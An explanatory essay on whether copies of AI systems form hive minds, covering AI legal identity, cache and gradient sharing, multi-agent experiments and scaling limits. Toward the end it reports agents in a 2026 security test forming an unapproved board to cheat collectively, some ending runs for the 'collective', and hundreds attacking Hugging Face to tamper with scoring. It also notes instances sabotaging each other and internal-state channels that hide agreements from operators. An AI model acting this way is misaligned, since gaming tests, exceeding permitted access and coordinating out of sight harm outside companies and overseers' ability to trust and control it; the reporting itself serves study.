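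Courts will need to decide whether copies of an AI are one agent or many before philosophers are likely to agree. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical householder in 2030 who accepts an AI agent's offer to speed up the internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult systems from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of the AI systems involved connected the house to a defence contractor's network. The agent and its copies may count as one agent or eighteen, and some of the other systems no longer exist.

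Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity the law needs. "Thin" identity ties each action to a responsible human. "Thick" identity picks out a lasting unit with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on whatever misbehaved and gives it a reason to stop. Copies, conversations and models are poor units for thick identity because they can disappear suddenly or pursue conflicting goals.

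Arbel and colleagues propose creating the unit by law. An "algorithmic corporation" would have human owners but AI managers. It could own money and computing power, and it could act only through a secure digital certificate. The managers would need those resources to pursue any goal, so they would have a strong reason to share the certificate only with systems that had the same goals as they did. Corporations that shared it carelessly would lose their assets and close. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving corporations to behave as coherent agents, however many models and instances they contain.

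This would give the courts a group agent they can count, and the law already provides for fining companies. But the count could be wrong, because one closely linked group of AI systems might run ten such corporations, just as one person can own ten companies. The register would then list ten agents where there was only one hive mind.

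## How AI systems could be joined

A thousand instances of one model are not a hive mind if no information passes between them. Engineers can link them in four main ways, which the table lists from loosest to tightest.

| Link | What passes between members | Who can use it | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages in language | Words, code or figures | Any model, and people | Until the conversation ends |
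| Shared files and memory | Notes, records and programs | Any model with access, and people | Until someone deletes the file |
| Exchange of internal states | Numbers from partway through a model's processing | Copies of one model, and some other models after conversion | Until the conversation ends |
| Averaging of gradients or weights | Changes to the parameters | Copies of one model | Until later training overwrites it |

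### Messages and shared files

Agents usually send each other text. A model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, each token conveys at most 16 bits, because $2^{16} = 65{,}536$. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of newer ways to link language models, gives a typical limit of 15 to 17 bits. The sender has to produce its message one token at a time, and the receiver then has to process the whole message again.

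Text can also be ambiguous. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) give the example of a coding model that tells a writing model where to insert a passage. The writing model doesn't recognise a certain mark as a paragraph separator, so it puts the passage in the wrong place. Standard message formats, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, prevent some of this confusion, but Fu and colleagues think rigid templates don't suit open-ended work.

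The great advantage of text is that people can read it, and so can any company's models. If a team of agents deletes a database, a manager can go through their messages to look for the reason.

Shared files let agents cooperate without running at the same time. One agent can solve a problem and save the solution for another to find a week later. Genewein and colleagues compare saved proofs, notes and software tools to human culture, because they save later instances from having to work everything out again. But saving a file doesn't change the model, so each instance has to find the right note and read it. A wrong note can also mislead every instance that reads it. Records may also leave out the reasons for a decision. If a doctor chose a drug partly because the patient looked pale but didn't write that down, an AI system that learns from the notes may copy the choice without knowing the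 reason.

### Exchange of internal states

One model can pass its key-value cache to another instead of describing its conclusions in words. The cache contains internal results that the model stores as it reads and looks up later. For each token, it holds a key, which helps the model find the result again, and a value, which the model then retrieves.

Liu estimates that a single internal state can hold more than 40,000 bits, thousands of times the limit for a token. However, this figure is storage capacity, and much of what is stored may be useless to the receiver.

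In Fu and colleagues' method, both models first read the question. A small network, trained separately for each pair of models, converts the sender's cache into the receiver's format and adds the result to the receiver's own cache. The receiver then answers. Neither model's parameters change. One pair of small models took 1,596 milliseconds to answer a question when they communicated in text, including 1,312 for the sender to write its message, and 445 milliseconds when they used caches. Fu and colleagues also report accuracy about 3% to 5% higher than with text.

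A receiver can become more accurate without making much use of the message. In *Draft-KV*, Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving the receiver a message about a different question. On one set of science questions, the cache method had raised accuracy by 15.44 points, and the wrong message reduced that gain by only 0.42 points. Nearly all the gain therefore came from the added network rather than the content of the message. Replacing the sender with stronger models, whose own accuracy was up to 29.85 points higher, raised the receiver's accuracy by only 3.54 points.

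Wu and colleagues then built a method where the content does matter. The sender drafts an answer and passes on its internal states from writing it. On a test of general knowledge, a small receiver scored 37.45% alone, 78.04% with the right messages from a larger model, and 36.40% with the wrong ones. This is good evidence of real communication, although drafting the answer uses up some of the time that caches are meant to save.

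*See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) notes that copies of one model can use each other's caches directly, while different models generally need a converter. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) describes a way to blend the caches of larger and smaller models without training a converter, but the caches must have the same dimensions, and the tests covered only one family of models.

People can't read a cache without special tools. Liu reports that developers are settling on using text where people need to check the work, and internal states for the steps in between. This saves time, but it would also hide the steps in which a group of agents might agree on something its operators would have stopped.

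### One round of gradient averaging

Unlike sharing messages, files or caches, averaging gradients across instances of a model changes its parameters, so every instance acquires what each one learns. Developers already use this method routinely to train large models.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, $w$, and predicts a taxi fare by multiplying the distance in kilometres by $w$. Two instances of the model both start with $w = 2$.

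1. Each instance receives its own data. Instance A gets a 1 km trip that cost €3, and instance B gets a 2 km trip that cost €8.
2. Each makes a prediction. A predicts €2 and B predicts €4, so both are too low.
3. Each calculates its gradient, which is how fast its squared error would change if $w$ rose. For a distance $x$ and a true fare $y$, the gradient is $2x(wx - y)$. This gives −2 for A and −16 for B. A negative gradient means that raising $w$ would reduce the error.
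4. The instances exchange their gradients and take the average, −9.
5. Each multiplies the average by a small step size, here 0.1, and subtracts the result from $w$. Both instances now have $w = 2.9$.

For any number of instances, the rule is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i$$

where $N$ is the number of instances, $g_i$ is the gradient of instance $i$, and $\eta$ is the step size. A larger model applies the same rule to every parameter.

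Instance A never processed the 2 km trip, but its prediction for that distance has risen from €4 to €5.80. Training on its own trip alone would have raised the prediction to €4.40. The two instances are also identical again, so they can start another round.

The result is the same as if one instance had studied both trips. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) checks this with four copies of a small network, which exchange only gradients and not the data. The averaged gradients matched those from a single machine to within 0.000000015, which is rounding error.

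*The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic case, with eight processors and a language model of 128 million parameters. Each processor handles 65,536 tokens and calculates a gradient of about 256 megabytes. After the processors exchange gradients, all eight copies of the model make the same update, based on all 524,288 tokens.

Averaging also dilutes what each instance contributes. In a group of a million, one instance's gradient counts for a millionth of the average. The group therefore learns common patterns quickly, but a fact that only one instance came across would barely change the parameters. A shared note would pass on that fact better.

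### The bandwidth comparison

A gradient contains one number for each parameter. If a model has a billion parameters and each number takes 16 bits, the gradient comes to 16 billion bits. *Professional or Amateur?*, a paper on how the brain assembles speech, gives 35 to 40 bits per second as the average for spoken languages. At 39 bits per second, a person would take about 13 years to convey what a 100-gigabit network link carries in under a fifth of a second:

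$$\frac{16 \times 10^{9}}{39} \approx 4.1 \times 10^{8} \text{ seconds} \approx 13 \text{ years} \qquad\qquad \frac{16 \times 10^{9}}{100 \times 10^{9}} = 0.16 \text{ seconds}$$

The comparison exaggerates the difference in useful knowledge, because a message can be useful without containing a billion numbers. "The bridge is closed" takes about a second to say and may save a driver an hour, because the driver already knows what bridges are for.

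Larger models also make the exchange much slower. Sending the gradient for a trillion-parameter model would take 160 seconds on the same link, and training repeats the exchange many thousands of times.

### Copies that train apart

Distant data centres can save bandwidth by exchanging updates less often. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each site trains its own copy for a set number of steps. The sites then average the changes in their parameters:

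$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\theta_{\text{start}} - \theta_m\right)$$

Here $M$ is the number of sites, $\theta_{\text{start}}$ is the set of parameters they all started from, and $\theta_m$ is site $m$'s current set. All the sites then use $\Delta$ to update the starting parameters. If they communicate every 100 steps instead of every step, traffic falls to about a hundredth.

In both methods, the group has to wait for its slowest member, which becomes a serious problem in very large groups because failures are frequent. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 2.4 million chips has a failure every 13 seconds. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a central program that combines updates from whichever sites are ready and lets the others catch up. In simulations of a cluster that size, the chips did useful work 40% of the time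 as a single closely linked group and 86% of the time as sixteen loosely linked groups.

Google has also used the method outside simulations. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that his team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Models trained this way averaged 64.1% in benchmark tests, compared with 64.4% for conventional training.

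Copies can train apart for only a limited time. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that more steps between exchanges lead to worse results, because the copies diverge and averaging them works less well. Averaging can even fail completely. Suppose a model multiplies two parameters together, and the right answer is 6. One copy has learned 2 and 3, and another has learned −2 and −3. Both are correct, but their average is 0 and 0, which gives 0.

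Developers can usually average the weights of copies that started from the same model and exchange updates often. This may not work for copies that have specialised for months. Training on one subject can also make a model worse at another, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A developer can avoid merging by having the instances send difficult cases to one central system, which trains on them and distributes a new version to every instance.

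### Six advantages of digital minds

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow with computing power:

- AI systems can take in and produce information very quickly. Current language models can read several books in seconds.
- They can think faster, or pursue more lines of thought at once.
- They can hold far more in working memory and memorise large parts of the internet.
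- They do not depend on one machine, and might even move to a better computer while running.
- Operators can copy them exactly, memories included, and so back them up, pause them and restore them.
- They can store, share and replay their experiences. Near-identical instances can also share averaged gradients.

The last two do most to make a hive mind possible. A Borg-like collective of similar instances could also be much more centralised than a human organisation. An AI chief executive could talk to every employee, while a human one can talk to only a few people a day and needs layers of managers to reach the rest.

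But near-identical members may have less to offer one another. Human groups benefit both from doing many things at once and from having members with different skills. Genewein and colleagues observe that today's AI agents are often only superficially specialised, since they may be the same model with different instructions. They consider it an open question whether such a group can become more than a faster version of one member.

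### Patel's fully automated firm

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applies these advantages to a company in *What fully automated firms will look like*. He assumes that AI can already do almost anything a person can, and is 25% confident that the essay is roughly right.

In his example, Google copies the AI equivalents of its best engineers a million times, along with whole teams that work well together. Copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace all 30,000 middle managers. These copies plan every product and review every change to the software, so one mind manages the whole company.

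The central AI, "mega-Sundar", might justify $100 billion a year in computing costs because its decisions are worth so much. It makes smaller, specialised copies of itself by distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. It sends these copies out and later merges what they have learned back into itself. A successful firm could also copy itself into a new industry, which human companies can't do because their skills and culture belong to particular people.

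Patel expects such firms to grow much larger than today's. He relies on the economist Ronald Coase's theory that companies exist because organising work internally can be cheaper than making a new contract for every job. If copies communicate at almost no cost, a company can do more of its work internally. But Patel doubts that one firm would take over the whole economy, because a firm still needs profits and losses to judge whether its plans are good.

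His claim that copies would have no interests apart from the firm's is too strong, because copies diverge as their contexts differ. After a year, the copy in charge of maps will have seen much more evidence about maps than the copy in charge of advertising. Even with identical values, they may disagree about which department should get the next billion dollars.

Mega-Sundar must also read what its copies send. Suppose Google has 10 million customer conversations a day, averaging 1,000 words each. That is 10 billion words, or 125,000 books of 80,000 words. At one book per second, a day's conversations would take almost 35 hours to read. Mega-Sundar could read summaries, as human executives do, or divide the reading among copies, but someone would then have to combine the copies' conclusions. Gradient averaging could process all the conversations in parallel, but it might lose a single important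 complaint.

Patel also predicts "approximately no miscommunication, ever again" once models exchange internal states. This looks optimistic given the experiments by Wu and colleagues, in which receivers often gained nothing from a message's content, although exact copies would at least avoid the conversion problem. Patel suggests that some form of discrete symbols may still be useful, because a narrow channel forces the sender to work out what is important.

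### Shulman's superorganisms

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considered how copies of brain emulations might come to act for the group. A brain emulation is software that imitates a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's job. Shulman defined a superorganism as a group of related emulations that are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

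Such a group would have a large economic advantage. People work much better when they are rested and focused, so an employer could save an emulation when it is at its best, start a copy for each short task and delete it afterwards. Shulman thought this might increase output several times over. The group could also try different teaching methods on thousands of copies, keep the most successful copies and delete the rest.

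An emulation that cared mainly about its own survival would resist deletion. One that cared about the group might accept it, as some soldiers accept death for their country. Others might not regard deletion as death if a copy from the night before carried on, since they would lose only a day's memories.

Deletion would also keep the group loyal. Its leaders could test one saved version thoroughly, make any number of copies with the same values, and replace each copy before experience changed those values. Shulman argued that competition would then favour superorganisms. Cheap copying would push wages down to the cost of the hardware, and a group with even a modest advantage could then outbid the others. He warned that a police force and army of identical copies could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

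In his January 2010 seminar *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman extended the argument to intelligent software in general. The need for willing members matters less for today's language models, since operators already stop instances without asking them. It would become important again if AI systems could resist.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson disputed the argument. When copies adapt to different jobs, there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A group that keeps returning to a single version therefore innovates less, and the version that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson added that shared values do not guarantee coordination, and that property rights, contracts and trade can provide most of the same benefits. He expected organisations to become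 somewhat larger, but not to cover a whole civilisation.

Hanson's objection about merging is the strongest, because deleting a copy every evening keeps its values fixed but also destroys whatever it learned that day. Shulman allows the group to save a new version after useful training, but its leaders would then have to test that version's loyalty again.

### Shared weights and shared faults

Copies with the same weights also have the same weaknesses. Suppose five people check a document, and each misses a tenth of the errors. If their mistakes are independent, only one error in 100,000 gets past all five. Five copies of a model that all miss the same tenth catch no more errors than one copy does.

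Real copies fall in between, because their contexts and random choices differ. But if half of each copy's misses come from a fault in the weights they share, the group will miss at least 5% of the errors, however many copies check the document. An attacker can exploit the same weakness, since a message that tricks one copy will probably trick many others.

Shared weights make repairs easier, because a developer who finds a fault can correct every copy with one update. A company could have models from different developers check each other to catch undiscovered faults. Those models can't average their gradients, and they generally need a converter to exchange internal states, so they would have to communicate mostly in text.

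## What happens when many AI systems work together

Linked AI systems can share information, but they don't necessarily achieve more as a group. To test whether they do, researchers compare the group with its best member working alone, or with the same number of agents working separately. The results range from large gains to large losses in performance, and the number of agents explains little of the difference.

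### Two million agents on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents. More than two million of them post, comment and vote there, and nobody scripts their conversations. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used it in *Superminds Test* to find out whether having many agents is enough to produce collective intelligence. They call a group collectively intelligent if it achieves more than its best member could alone.

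The researchers added their own agents, which looked like ordinary users and posted three kinds of task. The hardest tasks were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering many subjects. Only 35 of these posts received any comments. Four of the 35 had a comment with the right answer, and in three the discussion as a whole reached it. Working alone on the same 35 questions, GPT-5.2 got five right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got seven. Many Moltbook agents run on one of these two models. About three quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant, such as praise for an interesting question.

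The next task needed only school arithmetic, but the facts were split among comments by different agents. In one post, the question was how many points a basketball player scored over four years, and separate comments gave her games per year (40) and points per game (21). Of 103 such posts, 93 received no reply from the network's own agents. On the other ten, agents made 12 attempts and got 11 right.

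In the simplest task, a post gave a number and a rule, such as adding two, and each agent only had to write the next number. Of 50 posts, 35 received no reply, and only 6 of the 17 comments on the other 15 continued the sequence correctly.

The arithmetic task is the most informative because it separates ability from participation. Agents that tried to answer combined other agents' facts almost perfectly, but very few tried. Nobody had told them to, whereas the researchers had asked the lone models for answers. A stranger who posted exam questions on a human social network would probably get few replies too. The test is therefore good evidence that having many agents is not enough by itself, but it provides little evidence of what the same agents could do if they had a common task.

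### Small teams on a fixed budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with four kinds of team whose members worked on a common task. The comparison covered nine models and six benchmarks, in 260 combinations. The largest teams had about four agents. A single agent received about as much computation as a whole team, so a team could do better only by using its computation more effectively.

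The teams differed in how they communicated:

- In independent teams, the agents worked separately, and a program put their results together without comparing them.
- In centralised teams, one agent assigned the work and checked the results.
- In decentralised teams, the agents discussed the task until they agreed.
- Hybrid teams had a manager as well as some direct discussion.

| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
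|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Finding information on websites | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office work | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Work at a computer's command line | 34% | 35% | 28% |

Using a team lowered scores by an average of 0.3% across all six benchmarks and all four designs, but the effect varied widely between benchmarks. Teams scored 81% higher than the single agent in finance and 70% lower in Minecraft.

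The finance task is easy to divide. One agent can read a company's official filings while others look at news about regulation and at the company's operations, and a manager then combines their findings. A single agent must do all this in turn and often runs out of steps before it has searched enough. To make a wall in Minecraft, by contrast, an agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. A team split this into researching the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting. The first two jobs were pointless because the recipe takes one step to find and every agent could already see the inventory. The team then used much of its budget on messages.

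Kim and colleagues suggest that teams of AI agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of tasks. This is a useful rule of thumb, but their own data include exceptions. A single agent scored 63% at office work, and decentralised teams raised that to 66%. On command-line tasks, a single agent scored only 34%, yet centralised teams did worse.

The study also estimates how much extra work coordination failures caused. It reports this as a 17.2-fold growth in errors for independent teams and a 4.4-fold growth for centralised ones, but these figures do not count wrong answers. The share of failed tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. A manager that checks results is still valuable, but less so than the larger figures suggest.

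The newest models in the study date from 2025, and two of the benchmarks used only 20 tasks each. Results from four agents also can't show what thousands would do. The study's lasting contribution is its fixed budget, because a team with four times the budget of a single agent may do better only because its budget is larger.

### When agents share discoveries

Newer experiments compare agents that communicate with agents that do not, giving both the same budget. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared folder and no fixed roles. They tested the agents on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems that an agent must explore to solve.

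Three communicating agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved as many problems as 13 separate ones, and five solved as many as 33, so the advantage per agent grew from about 4 times to nearly 7 times. The team of five still solved only 8% of the problems, but teams could reliably solve some problems that no single agent could solve.

If a problem has three obstacles and each agent has a one-in-ten chance of getting past any one of them, a lone agent gets past all three only once in a thousand attempts. When agents share a folder, the first to get past an obstacle can write down how, and the others can start from there. No single agent then has to get past all three obstacles on its own, because a different agent can solve each one.

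Teams of four agents also did well on two research tasks. One was to pack shapes made of squares as densely as possible. The team's packing scored 0.922, compared with 0.893 for the best of four separate agents and 0.894 for the previous record. The other was to write the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with high accuracy. The team's program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best lone agent's program and 2,461 for the best one written by a person.

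Park and colleagues found that agents working separately may do better when computation is scarce or when progress has no clear measure. Density and file size are ideal measures because an agent can tell at once whether another agent's idea is an improvement. An agent reading another agent's draft of a novel has no such test and might adopt a bad idea.

An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) shows that comparing totals can easily overstate the benefit of having AI agents work as a team. A team of 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 security flaws in 15 open-source programs, while separate agents that searched assigned parts of the code found 21. However, the team used four times as many tokens, and about half of the flaws it found were in places where the separate agents had not been told to look. In the code that both searched, they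 found about the same number of flaws per token.

The team did find different flaws. Only 12 appeared on both lists, because the communicating agents chose where to look, built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. An organisation that wants to find as many flaws as possible should therefore use both methods.

### Facts that only one agent knows

A group can have all the information it needs and still choose badly. Psychologists study this with a "hidden profile", a decision in which the facts that everyone knows favour the wrong option. Suppose four agents must hire either Ana or Ben. All four know the same two good things about Ben, and each knows one good thing about Ana that the others don't. Each agent therefore prefers Ben, but together they know four good things about Ana and only two about Ben.

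*Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested 15 models on 65 such decisions. Groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The models could clearly weigh the evidence when they had all of it, but the groups failed to bring it together, much as human committees do when they spend a meeting discussing what everyone already knows.

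Anthropic ran a similar test in 2026 with groups of four. With most models, the groups chose correctly in 17% to 36% of cases, but groups of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model in the test, reached about 85%. Single agents given all the facts came close to 100%. Since group size did not change, the gap between models is one of the best reasons to expect better models to work together better. The test also shows that language is an unreliable way for agents to share what each has been told, even when they are copies of one model with identical parameters.

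### Work that agents must fit together

Agents that search for security flaws don't need each other's results, so a mistake by one does little harm to the rest. Agents that build a large program together depend on each other's work. Anthropic told groups of 10 to 80 agents to create a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. All the games were bad, with confusing screens and rules that were very hard to learn. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference.

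The newer models were better at combining their work. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the shared program and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but few were accepted, often because they conflicted with each other. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts, but only because each agent worked mostly on its own files. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 got most of its changes accepted while its agents worked on shared files.

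Identical weights do not give instances of a model a shared goal. In another Anthropic experiment, three instances of one model were each told to translate the same program into a different programming language, and none knew about the others. They soon took each other for saboteurs and began sabotaging each other's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

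A larger team can also cost more per member. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents that built web applications. The title refers to a 1975 book by the software engineer Fred Brooks, who argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents and then rose, so each new agent also increased the number of tokens the others used. Token use measures cost and not quality, so eight is not necessarily the best team size, and a company might find a larger team worth paying for if the result were good enough.

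### The Navier–Stokes proof

The most impressive result from a large group of AI systems is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The equations describe how fluids move, and people use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time.

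OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a fluid can break down. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth outside force acts on it. A vortex then spirals inward, stretches and speeds up without limit, while the fluid's total energy stays finite. The proof establishes statements C and D of the official problem, and a computer has checked it in the proof language Lean. It does not settle whether a fluid with no outside force can break down in the same way.

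The agents ran on an internal model considerably stronger than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI launched the effort on 1 September 2026, after its researchers heard rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved. It divided the agents into groups whose members could communicate with one another, and gave different groups different versions of the problem. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and took 88 hours. Writing and checking the Lean version with GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours.

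People made several important decisions along the way. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations in about 50 hours, OpenAI's staff judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents over from other problems and gave them the Euler solution. The Euler equations describe a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out motion. The staff encouraged groups to try different approaches, and later used OpenAI's Codex software to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to others. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

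The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes, or about 48,000 tokens per message. Spread evenly over 10,000 agents and 88 hours, the messages come to about three per agent per hour. The agents therefore did most of their thinking separately, more like researchers at a very large institute who often exchange short memos than like a hive mind such as the Borg.

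OpenAI has not reported how a smaller group, or 10,000 separate agents, would have done with the same model. The agents also switched to a more highly trained version during the effort, so nobody can say how much of the success came from the group and how much from the model. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports a cost in the "millions of dollars", so it is unlikely that anyone will repeat the work with 100 and then 1,000 agents for comparison. The Euler result suggests that a hundred agents with this model could already do extraordinary mathematics.

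### An unplanned organisation

OpenAI designed the Navier–Stokes groups, but agents can also organise themselves. In July 2026 the company was testing agents' computer-security skills, and each agent had its own task in a separate environment. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined what the agents did in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

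One agent concluded that it could not solve its task legitimately and set up a message board that OpenAI had not approved. More than 50 agents posted on it within a few hours. Between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 agents used it to help each other cheat, and they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon divided the work among themselves. In his summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) describes how the founder of the board passed its work to another agent, which had the same task but a larger budget. That agent then directed a significant part of the research into cheating. Others took on separate projects, tested each other's ideas and shared what worked. Some agreed to end their own runs early to gain information for what they called the "collective" in their messages. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. Their most common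 reason was to learn how the test was scored, so that they could trick or tamper with the scoring.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* adds that the board made the agents more capable because they could use methods other agents had found.

These 1,200 agents achieved far more together than the two million on Moltbook, probably because they had something to gain from one another. They faced similar obstacles, so one agent's discovery was immediately useful to the next. They shared information and, to a large extent, a goal. Control was much looser. One agent coordinated many of the projects but could not commit the whole group, and about 500 agents stayed out of the attack. The agents that ended their runs early resemble the members of Shulman's superorganisms, who would sacrifice themselves for the group. Overall, though, the group was an improvised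 organisation and only partly a hive mind.

### Amdahl's law

Some work has to happen in order, however many workers are available. Amdahl's law, named after the American computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the greatest possible gain in speed:

$$S(n) = \frac{1}{(1-p) + \dfrac{p}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of agents, $p$ is the share of the work they can divide between them, and $S(n)$ is how many times faster they finish than one agent would.

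Suppose a job takes one agent 100 hours, and 5 of those hours go to steps that each depend on the result of the one before. Ten agents can divide the other 95 hours and finish in 5 + 9.5 = 14.5 hours, which is 6.9 times as fast. A thousand agents need just over 5 hours. However many agents share the job, it takes more than 5 hours, so they can never be 20 times as fast as one agent.

| Agents | Speed-up if 5% of the work is sequential | Speed-up if 1% is sequential |
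|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 50.3 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 91.0 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 99.0 |

The law shows why multiplying agents by hours is misleading. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours add up to about 100 years of work for one agent. But if 1% of the Navier–Stokes effort had been sequential, a single agent could have done the same work in about a year. The 1% figure is only an illustration, because OpenAI has not published the actual share.

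Amdahl's law also overestimates the speedup, because it leaves out the time agents spend communicating. If every agent must keep in touch with every other, ten agents form 45 pairs and a thousand form 499,500. A manager or a shared folder avoids most of these links, but someone still has to read what everyone writes. The Minecraft teams lost so badly partly because their tasks were mostly sequential and communicating still took time.

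But the sequential share can change. If a better tool lets agents test ten designs at once instead of one after another, $p$ and the ceiling both rise.

### A thousand agents that count as ten

Groups also disappoint when their members make the same mistakes. Suppose $n$ judges estimate the weight of an ox and a clerk averages their answers. If their errors are independent, the errors tend to cancel out, and the variance of the average (a measure of how far it typically strays) is $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one judge's error. If every pair of errors has a correlation of $r$, the variance is larger:

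$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1 + (n-1)r\big)$$

The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally reliable. Setting $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$ equal to the expression above gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With 1,000 agents and a correlation of 0.1, this is 1,000 ÷ 100.9, or about 9.9, so the thousand agents are only as good as about ten independent ones.

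| Agents | Effective number if $r$ = 0.01 | If $r$ = 0.1 | If $r$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 100.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

The effective number cannot exceed $1/r$. With 1,000 agents and a correlation of 0.1, adding another 999,000 agents barely raises the effective number, while halving the correlation nearly doubles it.

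The formula applies to averages and roughly to votes, but not to a search in which one success is enough and a computer can check it. If one agent in 10,000 finds a proof, the group has succeeded. This is a large part of why mathematics suits groups of agents so well. Similarity still hurts a search, because agents that all try the same approach will get stuck in the same place.

In several of Anthropic's experiments, AI agents made similar choices. In one group that started work at the same moment, 18 of 30 agents gave their copy of a program the same name. In another, where each agent could build anything, more than half chose one of two kinds of program and ran into similar failures. Similar choices can also overload a shared resource. When agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity, they all sent requests as fast as they could. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of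 which the system accepted 117.

### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Using models from different companies may not solve the problem. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that a model tends to repeat itself when it answers open-ended questions, and that different models also give similar answers. In its best-known example, models asked to write a metaphor about time gave answers that fell into only two groups.

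The title uses "hivemind" for likeness, not for connection. The models exchanged no messages, so they are similar minds rather than a hive mind.

The evidence is also weaker than it first looked. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three of the main results. When Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the metaphors by what each compared time to, they did not find two groups. The original study had also measured similarity against answers to unrelated questions, which is too easy a test. Two people asked to name a fruit will give more similar answers than one asked about fruit and another about football, even if they think nothing alike. Some extra similarity remained under a fairer comparison. Different instructions reliably made the answers more varied, although the original study had concluded that developers would need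 to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the effect is real.

Neither study gives a value of $r$ for the formula, because $r$ is the correlation between models' errors and a metaphor can't be wrong. Two models might write the same poem about a river and still make different mistakes in a tax return. Anyone who relies on a group of models to check important work should measure how often they fail on the same cases.

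### Whether a million agents would be superintelligent

Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that more agents mainly help a group solve problems faster and do much less to help it solve harder ones. The gains also shrink very quickly as the group grows. He compares the gains measured in experiments with those assumed in forecasts of runaway self-improvement and finds the measured gains far smaller. If both trends are extended to a billion agents, the gap grows to many orders of magnitude.

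Small experiments don't provide strong evidence about a billion agents, and Naam acknowledges that he has less data than he would like. He also points out that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose by only 60%. These figures are a good warning against treating activity as progress, but they don't isolate the effect of teamwork, because a shortage of chips for experiments could have produced the same result.

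Park and colleagues' results contradict the strongest version of Naam's claim, since their teams solved problems that no single agent could. But a team of five is very small, and much of the teams' success came from clear feedback. Naam is most persuasive about research that needs new concepts, where agents can't easily tell which of a thousand ideas is promising.

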